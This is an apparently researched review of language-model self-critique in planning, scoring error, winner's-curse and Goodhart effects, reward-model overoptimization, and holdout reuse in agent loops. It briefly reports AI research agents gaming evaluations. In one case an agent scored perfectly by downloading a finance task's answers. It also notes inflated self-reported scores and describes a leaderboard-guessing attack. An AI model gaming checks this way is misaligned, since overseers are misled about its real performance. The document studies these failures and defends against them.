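*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 with one answer per problem. In the self-critique loop, it responded to a separate prompt to judge the plan and explain any fault, then planned again using that feedback, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 55 problems this way, and 88 when the plan checker VAL replaced it as the critic.

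The self-critique loop usually failed by accepting a bad plan. GPT-4 had approved the final plan in 38 of the 45 problems the loop got wrong. That 84% overstates f, the rate at which GPT-4 accepted wrong plans, because the loop stops at the first acceptance, so nearly every final plan is an accepted one. The loop averaged 3.48 plans per problem, or about 348 in all, and GPT-4 accepted 92 of them. If nearly all the rejected plans were wrong, f was only about 13%. GPT-4 still let through 38 bad plans because each rejection led to another plan that it could wrongly accept.

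*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test to more tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "feast" or "succumb" for actions. The last column below gives the results when GPT-4 answered the same prompt up to 15 times, with no feedback, until a sound checker accepted an answer.

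| Solved out of 100 | One answer | Self-critique | Sound checker, first error reported | Sound checker, 15 fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique did worse than a single answer on three of the four tasks. Two of those differences amount to only a few problems and could be chance, but the fall from 16 to 2 in graph colouring is not. In a separate test of the critic, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often objecting to connections that did not exist. Its acceptance rate was lower for right answers (t, about 4%) than for wrong ones (f, 6.5%), so the formula predicts a loss.

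For Blocksworld, the same test gave 85% for t and 19% for f. With p at 40%, the formula gives 75%, well above the loop's 55%. Differences in difficulty between problems explain much of the gap. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance on every problem, 15 fresh tries with a sound checker would have solved nearly all 100, but 15 tries solved 68 and 25 tries solved 72. If GPT-4 instead had no chance on 28 of the problems and a 56% chance on each of the others, the formula gives 61%, which is close to the measured result for a sample of 100.

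Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback hardly matters. Their results support this on three tasks. In Blocksworld, however, the model solved 87 problems when it was told the first error in its plan, compared with 60 when it was told only that the plan was wrong, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

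Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argued on theoretical grounds that a language model may be no better at checking plans than at making them, because it does both by retrieving something that resembles an answer. People expect self-critique to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. This is provable for many computational problems when a program follows a correct procedure, but Kambhampati argued that a language model follows no such procedure. He recommended using language models to generate ideas and external verifiers to certify plans. He suspected that self-critique had gained its good reputation on tasks such as essay writing, where no sound checker exists to reveal the critic's mistakes.

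Bohnet and colleagues then obtained much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. They give the critic the domain's rules and tell it to write out each action's preconditions, check each one against the current state, and write out the resulting state, which is roughly what VAL does in code. If the model finds a fault, it writes a new plan with the earlier plans and critiques in its context, for up to ten rounds. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model wrote five critiques of each plan and took a majority vote, while the same loop with a validator reached 91.5%.

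The gains were uneven, as the results with a single critique per plan show:

| Problems solved | No critique | Self-critique | Validator as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

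In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Mini-Grid, a robot finds its way through locked rooms. The gain on the hard Mini-Grid problems is within the margin of error. Even a perfect critic leaves most of the Mystery Blocksworld and hard Logistics problems unsolved, so the planner is the main obstacle. On Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the small open model Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

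The instructions to the critic account for much of the disagreement with the earlier papers. On 1,000 somewhat larger Blocksworld problems, Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another. With the full prompt, the loop raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. It reached 74.4% without the domain's rules and 64.0% without the three steps as well. When the prompt no longer told the model to verify each action, the loop reached only 57.5%, up from 56.1%. It also used little more than half as many model calls, because the critic approved plans sooner.

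In another test, Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini the prompts from the earlier studies, with the problems in ordinary English. Accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 19.2%, whereas the same model had gained 36 points with a different set of prompts. The earlier studies' prompts raised accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0% when the problems were in PDDL and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

So a model's t and f depend on how it does the checking. GPT-4 approved too many bad plans when it was asked for a verdict on a whole plan. When a capable model is asked to track the state through every action, it only has to look up a few facts at a time, and it makes fewer mistakes. Kambhampati was right that checking isn't automatically easier for a language model, but it can become easier when the task has explicit rules and the model applies them one by one. The advice to use a sound checker where one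 exists also stands, since the validator did at least as well as a single self-critique in every row of the table, and false acceptances remained the most common error of the self-critique loop.

### Planning ability in 2026

Much of the early dispute concerned models that could barely plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since extended to models from 2026, tested newer ones on 360 new problems in eight domains. Its Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with a handful in the earlier tests, and some solutions ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

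Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. The best symbolic planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell to 152. Renaming had ruined GPT-4's performance, which Kambhampati had treated as evidence that GPT-4 was retrieving familiar plans. Gemini recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there, but on the other four it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the renaming.

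Language models still do worse than symbolic planners in some domains. On 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the symbolic planner LAMA solved 34. Symbolic planners also run on one processor core and often finish in seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips. The study covers only finding any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues note that symbolic planners keep a decisive lead there.

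When the planner is better, the plans a checker accepts are more likely to be valid. Gemini's score corresponds to a p of 0.68, and with t at 0.9 and f at 0.1 the formula gives 95%, compared with 86% when p was 0.4. But Gemini returned no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. VAL can identify those problems with very little computation, and a loop can then use its remaining tries on them.

### Plans that meet every constraint and still fail

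VAL tests whether each action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. Outside formal planning, the first test is often much easier to write than the second. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the second test. It has 307 household tasks, such as opening a tight jar or getting the wrinkles out of a shirt. Each task has hidden constraints, on average about 20 on what the house contains and 22 on what the user will tolerate. For example, the house may have no iron, and the user may dislike anything that gets very hot.

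The agent proposes a plan, and a language model, GPT-5.4, checks it for broken constraints. If it finds any, the agent learns about some of them and tries again. The loop ends when a plan breaks no constraint, when the agent has gone two turns in a row without running into a new constraint, or after 20 turns. Three other language models then grade the plan from 1 to 5 on qualities such as physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. The plan passes if it averages at least 4 on every quality.

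| | Ended with a plan that met all constraints | Also passed the quality rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.58% | 67.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.21% | 34.53% |

Gemini does slightly better than GPT-5 when plans are judged only on constraints, but it succeeds about half as often when quality also counts. The same Gemini model had outperformed the best symbolic planner on PDDL problems, where the checker also tests whether the plan reaches the goal.

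GPT-5's plan for repairing the damaged wiring of a table lamp shows what happens without a goal test. The final plan is to unplug the lamp, tie a plastic bag over the plug, write a warning on the bag, pack the lamp in a box and put the box on a high shelf. This is safe but leaves the lamp broken, and the graders gave it 1.33 for effectiveness. As the loop rules out more tools and methods, attempting less becomes an easy way to satisfy the remaining requirements. Gemini's plan for a blocked toilet fails differently. The plan is to pour in ice cubes and flush so that the ice pushes the blockage through, which wouldn't work because ice floats.

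The size of the gap depends on the graders and the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, GPT-5 succeeds on 84.69% of tasks, only five points below its rate of satisfying the constraints, while Gemini succeeds on 68.73% and still has a wide gap. Liu and colleagues also had people grade 240 of the final plans. More than 80% of the human scores were within one point of the language models' average, but agreement was weakest on physical plausibility and effectiveness, the qualities on which plans most often failed. Language-model judges can also be too generous, as a later section discusses. The constraint check is also less reliable than VAL, since it exactly matched the human verdict on only about 90% of the turns that people reviewed.

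Forgotten constraints explain little of the gap. When Liu and colleagues listed every disclosed constraint in the prompt on each turn, the share of plans that met all constraints typically rose by 5 to 15 points, but success on the full test rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models.

They also tried adding the rubric to the loop. When a plan met every constraint but failed the rubric, the agent received the graders' complaints and had up to six more turns to revise. The share of tasks that passed both tests rose by about 10 points. Some of that gain may come from fitting the graders, because the same three models wrote the complaints and graded the revised plans. The share of plans that met all constraints fell by about 20 points for the two proprietary models and 40 for the two open ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents focused on the newest complaint and broke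 constraints they had previously met.

A stricter acceptance rule would have prevented that fall. The graders criticized only plans that already met every constraint, so the loop could have kept each one until a revision did too.

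## Why the best-scoring plan is worse than its score

When a loop keeps the highest-scoring plan, that plan's score is too high on average, even if the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose three delivery routes are equally good, and each one's score is its true outcome plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. The planner keeps the route with the highest score, and on average that score is 0.85 units above the route's true outcome. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

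The overstatement shrinks when the options differ more in true value. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that if each of the three options is one unit better than the next, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overstates its choice by 0.54 units on average. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) With three units between neighbours, the planner picks the best one 98% of the time and the overstatement falls to 0.07. A refinement loop that has run for a while is closer to the case of equal options, because late revisions are mostly small changes to one plan.

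### How the overstatement grows with search

Now suppose the plans vary in quality, and their outcomes U follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is M = U + e, where e is the total error, both lasting and chance. The error is independent of U and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

If s is 1, a plan that scores 4 might have an outcome of 4 and no error, or an outcome of 0 and an error of 4. Both are very unlikely, since extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare. An outcome of 2 with an error of 2 is the likeliest combination. In general, plans that score m have an average outcome of

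E[U | M = m] = m / (1 + s²)

Let k be the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so for the best-scoring of N independent plans,

expected score = k √(1 + s²)

expected outcome = k / √(1 + s²)

| Plans tried | Score, s = 1 | Outcome, s = 1 | Score, s = 3 | Outcome, s = 3 |
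|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.18 | 1.22 |

Under these assumptions, more search always helps, but it also widens the gap between the winning plan's score and its outcome. With the noisier score, going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the winning plan's score by more than 4 units and its outcome by about 0.4.

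Measuring plans more accurately can improve the outcome more than considering extra plans. A planner with s = 3 and enough computation for 900 measurements could score 900 plans once each, for an expected outcome of about 1.0. If it instead scored 100 plans nine times each and averaged the results, s would fall to 1 and the expected outcome would be 1.77. Averaging reduces only chance error, not lasting errors such as the closed bridge on the map.

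### Shrinking the score

A planner that knows s can use the formula for E[U | M = m] to correct its scores. It moves each score towards the average plan's score by multiplying the distance between them by 1/(1 + s²). When s is 1, a winning score of 3.55 shrinks to 1.77, which is the plan's expected outcome. If the standard deviation of outcomes is not 1, the factor is Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)).

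When every plan's score has the same error variance, shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the planner picks the same plan and only the forecast of its value improves. Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are more precise than others. For example, a score of 3 with s = 3 shrinks to 0.3, while a score of 2 with s = 1 shrinks to 1.0, so the plan with the lower original score is the better choice.

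Shrinking can also change whether a revision is worth accepting. Suppose revisions make a plan 5 points worse on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the error in the measured change has a standard deviation of 10. The shrinkage factor is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. A revision that seems to gain 10 points is 15 points above the average revision. Shrinking reduces that difference to 3 points, so the revision is still expected to make the plan 2 points worse. A revision would need a measured gain of more than 20 points to be worth accepting.

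*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this theory on loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. After the first rewrite, most new versions were worse than the current one, and only 4% to 39% were better, depending on the setting.

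The formula applies most directly to rewrites accepted in the first round, before the loop has reused its test items. With 16 items, their measured gain exceeded the real gain by 9.1 points on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 items the gap was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1 against 1.3. The agreement is good only on average, and on a banking task with 16 items the gap was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0. By the end of the runs, the loops' own scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

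GEPA, a published system for improving prompts, had the same problem. With 16 validation items, its score rose by 38.8 points on question sorting, but the real gain was 19.2. On the banking task, the score rose by 18.8 and the real gain was 1.2. On school mathematics, the score rose by 6.2 while real performance fell by 0.9.

Shrinking the measured gains removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs with 16 items, but the corrected figures were still off by as much as 8.5 points in individual settings. The four rewrites in a round are all scored against the same current instruction on the same items, so they share an error that comparing them with one another can't reveal.

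Shrinking also did not lead to better instructions. An acceptance rule based on it ended 2.1 points below plain hill-climbing, a difference that could be due to chance. More test items helped on question sorting, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, but made no clear difference on the mathematics task.

### Heavy-tailed errors

All these calculations assume that large errors are rare, as they are in a normal distribution. An error distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, and a *light tail* otherwise. The tail matters because a long search finds extreme scores, and whether those scores reflect very good plans or very large errors depends on which are easier to find.

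If the outcomes are still normally distributed but the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, doubling a large error makes it only about eight times rarer. Beyond a certain score, higher-scoring plans then have worse outcomes on average. Plans that score 3 have an average outcome of about 1.0, while those that score 10 average about 0.4 and those that score 100 average about 0.04. An outcome of 10 is so improbable that a score of 10 almost always comes from a large error in scoring an ordinary plan.

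In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version. If the error is independent of the outcome and has a heavy tail, and the outcome's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the expected outcome returns to that of a randomly chosen plan as the planner demands ever higher scores. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although here the search is only wasted and leaves people no worse off than a random choice would. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and outcomes have no upper limit, the expected outcome grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had also concluded that the tail of the error determines how much damage optimising a measure does.

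A bug in the scoring code can make a plan score better than it should. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agent wrote its own scoring code using log loss, a measure on which 0 is perfect. The code stored the correct answers as words but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. As a result, the function returned 0.0 for any predictions. A search that selects programs by this score will keep this one permanently, because no other program can score better.

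If one program in 1,000 has such a bug, a search through 100 programs has about a 10% chance of ending with one, and a search through 10,000 will almost certainly end with one.

Learned evaluators may be safer in this respect. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are language models trained to predict how people would rate a text. On tens of thousands of samples, the scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but doesn't prove it, because sampling rarely reaches the extreme scores that a strong search would find.

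### Errors that depend on the plan

Light-tailed scoring error protects the planner only if the error is independent of the plan's quality. Suppose half of all plans are right and half are wrong. Right plans' scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Wrong plans' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, because the evaluator scores them less consistently.

| Plans scoring above | Share that are right |
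|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.5% |

Moderate selection helps here, but strong selection is far worse than choosing at random, because wrong plans take nearly all the top places even though they score lower on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N as a competition between the upper tails of the scores of correct and wrong answers. It finds that more samples can lower accuracy even when scores are normally distributed, if the scores of wrong answers vary enough.

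Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence when outcomes are continuous. Let a be the variance of the outcome, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if better plans tend to have lower errors. If outcome and error are jointly normal with mean zero, plans with a high score m have an average outcome of about

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

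If outcomes vary more than errors do, the multiplier is positive whatever the covariance, and search keeps helping. Whether positive or negative, the multiplier is the same at every score, so this model can't produce an outcome that first rises and then falls as the score increases. That pattern requires the relationship between outcome and error to change as scores become extreme.

In another of their examples, outcomes average 1 and the largest errors occur mostly in the worst plans. With one choice of constants, plans that score above 20 have an average outcome of about 0.0025. A lighter error tail makes the outcome fall faster in this example, so the tail alone doesn't determine whether a long search is safe.

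### The rise-and-fall curve

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. A language model then wrote N answers to each prompt, and the gold model scored the answer that the proxy scored highest.

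They described the amount of selection by a distance, d. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers' distribution has moved from the language model's usual one. For best-of-N,

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0 for a single answer, 3.6 for 100 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. The gold score, measured as the gain R over an unselected answer, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

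Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly further selection reduces that gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 at about 150 answers. By 60,000 answers it has dropped to about 0.66, although the proxy score is still rising.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still held at N = 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards. They also found that β falls steadily as the proxy gets larger, so a better evaluator can withstand more selection.

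Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the outcome would keep rising with the score. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, since answers that exploit the proxy's mistakes may have features people dislike. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has established which features are responsible.

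The specific constants are now of historical interest because the experiments used GPT-3-generation models. The gold model was also an imperfect substitute for human raters, so the measurements don't capture any error it shared with them or introduced on its own.

Refinement loops may also do worse than the best-of-N curve suggests. Best-of-N always samples from the same model, so d grows very slowly with N. In the reinforcement-learning runs of Gao and colleagues, each step started from the result of the last, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A loop that revises its own plan also builds on earlier steps, so it may take far fewer scorings to reach plans that the evaluator scores inaccurately.

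Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model's scores.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-N experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The number of comparisons used to train the proxy varied from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain from selection grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is directly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data raises the peak by only about 40%. The experiment doesn't establish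 the exact shape, because a plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost equally well.

Their theory explains why both data and search have diminishing returns. The possible gain depends on the smaller of the amount of selection and the logarithm of the amount of preference data. Once the data are the limit, sampling more answers can't help. A planner can't use the score to decide when to stop, because the score doesn't show when the search has passed the peak.

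### AIRA2: fixing the evaluation

The most informative experiment on evaluation in a long-running loop comes from AIRA2, a research agent built at Meta. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested it on 30 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, in which entrants write programs that learn from labelled data and make predictions for new cases. AIRA2 uses eight language-model agents, each with its own GPU, to write and debug these programs, and it keeps a pool of the results. Whenever an agent is free, it receives one or two programs from the pool, chosen with a strong preference for high scores, and tries to improve or combine them.

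Earlier agents of this type usually tested their own programs. They decided how to divide the labelled data, wrote the scoring code and reported the score. The winner's curse substantially worsened their results. In one earlier study, choosing the final program by its true test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

AIRA2 takes the evaluation out of the agents' hands. Before the search starts, it divides the labelled data once and uses the same division for every program:

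- 80% is for training, and the agents can see it.
- 10% is for search. AIRA2 scores each program on these cases in a separate computing environment, and the agents see the score but not the labels.
- 10% is for selection. Neither the agents nor the search sees these scores, and AIRA2 uses them only at the end to choose the final program.

The competition's own test data then show how good that choice was. Results are given as percentile ranks, which are where the program would have placed among the competition's entrants, from 0 (last) to 100 (first). All the versions below used Gemini 3.0 Pro.

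| Mean percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA2, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the evaluation protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Without evolution, 8 GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Full AIRA2, 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Two extra days of search added about four points with the protocol, but without it the score went from 56.8 to 56.3. The standard errors are around four points, so that slight drop means little, but the gaps of 15 and 20 points between the two versions are too large to put down to chance. The full system scored higher despite giving up a fifth of its training data. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached 81.5 at 24 hours and 83.1 at 72 hours.

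The version without evolution is parallel sampling. Its eight workers wrote each program with no memory of earlier attempts, and AIRA2 picked the best one using the selection data. This version improved quickly, then levelled off near the result that a single GPU reached with evolution. This favours revision more clearly than most of the comparisons at equal token counts described earlier. Training a program can take hours, so GPU time is the scarce resource here, and the extra tokens in a revision prompt matter less.

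Earlier researchers had seen similar agents stall or get worse over time and blamed overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted its programs to peculiarities of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used their two hidden sets to test this explanation. If the search were overfitting, choosing the final program by its search score should give worse and worse test results as the run went on, and choosing by the untouched selection data should do clearly better. Instead, test results kept improving with both methods, and the difference between them was marginal. Even choosing by the test data themselves, which no real entrant could do, would have added only about four points.

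They conclude that noise in the evaluation had caused the stall. When each program is scored on its own division of the data, a mediocre program can score highest because its validation cases happened to be easy. When all programs are scored on the same fixed set, easy cases tend to raise every score and leave the ranking mostly intact. The fixed set may not measure any one program more accurately, but it compares programs more reliably, which has the same effect as a smaller s in the first table.

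The experiment supports this explanation only in part. It shows that the agents memorised little when they saw one number per program and no labels, which is when memorising is hardest. Agents in the earlier systems could see their validation labels and may well have overfitted to them. Removing the protocol also removed all its protections at once, so scoring bugs and inflated self-reports could account for some of the 15 to 20 points. Testing a version with a fixed data split but visible labels would help separate these causes.

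Hiding labels also fails if the agent can find them elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit of the code found only six free of problems. On one of the other five, a question-answering task about finance, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the answers from a public repository and looking them up.

The small difference between the search and selection data may not last in longer runs either. Many of these programs took hours to train, which limited how often the search could use its 10% of the data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that real overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power. Smith's motif-finding agents, whose programs ran much faster, had already produced a case where the search score rose while held-out accuracy fell.

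## Reusing one test set for many revisions

AIRA2's agents saw their scores but not the labels behind them. Each score still carries a little information about the labels, and an agent that uses scores to decide what to try next carries that information into its later programs. Those programs may then do better on the test cases than on new ones. This is *adaptive overfitting*, which Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define as overfitting that comes from reusing a test set. (Many papers call a reused test set a validation set, and keep the term "test set" for cases that the loop never touches.)

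The winner's curse is a separate problem, which appears even when a planner writes every plan before scoring the first one. The usual statistical corrections for it account for the number of plans, but they assume that the plans don't depend on the test cases. A revision written in response to earlier scores breaks that assumption. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that fresh test cases in every round would remove this dependence, but not the errors from picking the best of several candidates or from testing many times.

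### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

On Kaggle, entrants can submit predictions many times. A public leaderboard shows how each submission scores on some of the hidden labels, and the remaining labels decide the winner. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose every label is 0 or 1. The attacker then takes three steps:

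1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Submit a final list that gives, for each case, the majority answer among the kept lists.

If the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, the kept lists are right on about 50.6% of them on average. Each list's advantage over chance is small, but a majority vote combines these advantages. After 1,000 random lists, the final list should be right on about 61% of the 4,000 cases, but it is still right only half the time on any other case. Picking the best of the 1,000 lists would give a score of only about 52.6%, so most of the false progress comes from using the scores to build a new list.

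The attacker's advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels behind the leaderboard. Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack unless the rounding is about as coarse as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 leaderboard labels and scores rounded to five decimal places, the leaderboard score improved steadily while accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed at chance. A refinement loop could do something similar by accident, since combining the predictions of several high-scoring models is a standard way to improve accuracy.

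### A limit on the error

The damage is limited if the loop learns little about the test set. Suppose the final plan depends on the test set only through a message that can take K different values. Then the loop can end with at most K different plans, and the test cases play no part in determining what those plans are. Suppose also that each case gives a score between 0 and 1, and that somebody drew the n cases independently from the population of interest. For any one of the K plans, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average test score differs from its population average by more than w:

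P(difference > w) ≤ 2e^(−2nw²)

The chance that this happens to at least one of the K plans is at most K times as large. Setting 2Ke^(−2nw²) equal to δ and solving for w gives

w = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the final plan's score is at most w, however the loop used the message. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states the argument in terms of description length. A message of b bits has at most 2^b values, so a loop that receives only a short message can't overfit much.

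With 5,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows.

| What the loop learns | Possible messages | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 50 yes-or-no answers | 2^50 | 6.2 points |
| 50 exact accuracies | 5,001^50 | 21 points |

These are worst cases, and most loops will have much smaller errors. But this argument gives no useful guarantee for a loop that receives 50 exact scores, though it does for one that receives 50 yes-or-no answers.

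Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a system that checks results from the training data against the test set. If the two agree, it confirms this without giving a number. It gives an answer, with noise deliberately added, only if they disagree. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask very many questions.

### The Ladder and its one-bit version

Scoring every submission accurately is too much to ask of a leaderboard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do it for many more than n² submissions if each can depend on the earlier answers. Blum and Hardt's Ladder avoids this difficulty by tracking only the best submission so far. The organiser chooses a step size, and for each submission the Ladder

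1. computes the error rate on the test set;
2. compares it with the best error rate published so far;
3. publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step size, if it is lower by more than one step; and
4. otherwise repeats the old rate.

Suppose the step size is 1 point and the published error is 30%. If a submission has an error of 29.4%, the Ladder reports 30% again. A submission with an error of 28.3% beats the old rate by more than a point, so the Ladder publishes its error, rounded to 28%. The next submission has to get below 27% to change the published error.

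An entrant can't tell from a repeated answer whether the submission was slightly better or far worse. The published rate can fall only a limited number of times, so few sequences of answers are possible, and the argument about K messages applies. With a suitable step size, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(k/n).

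Choosing the step size in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version requires a new submission to beat the best one so far by about one standard error, calculated from the case-by-case differences between the two. They describe this test as mainly heuristic, but it withstood a version of the guessing attack adapted to exploit it. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. It may be less safe with small samples, where *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting of the leaderboard.

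*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) simplifies the Ladder for AI agents. In this version, the agent learns only whether each new model beats the best one so far. There is no minimum improvement, but the process stops after a fixed number of queries or a fixed number of improvements, whichever comes first.

The first model always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. By the time of the j-th improvement in a run of up to T queries, the agent has learned only when the other j − 1 improvements happened, so the number of possible histories is at most the number of ways to choose j − 1 queries from T − 1. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements, and divided the 5% chance of error equally among the seven. With 5,000 test cases, this gives:

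| Improvement | Possible histories | Half-width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

All seven intervals hold simultaneously with 95% probability. This is true however adaptive the agent is, provided the experimenters fix both limits before the run. For classification tasks, a sharper inequality shrinks the intervals, by about half when accuracy is near 94%.

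An interval several points wide can show that a long run made progress, but not that a particular small revision helped. Sun and colleagues built a stricter system, REUSE, to judge individual revisions. It compares a revision with the current program on the same test cases and counts only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails. A revision that is no better should win at most half of these cases. REUSE requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows, and it reports only which revision, if any, it has accepted. The proposer can still see detailed scores on separate development data.

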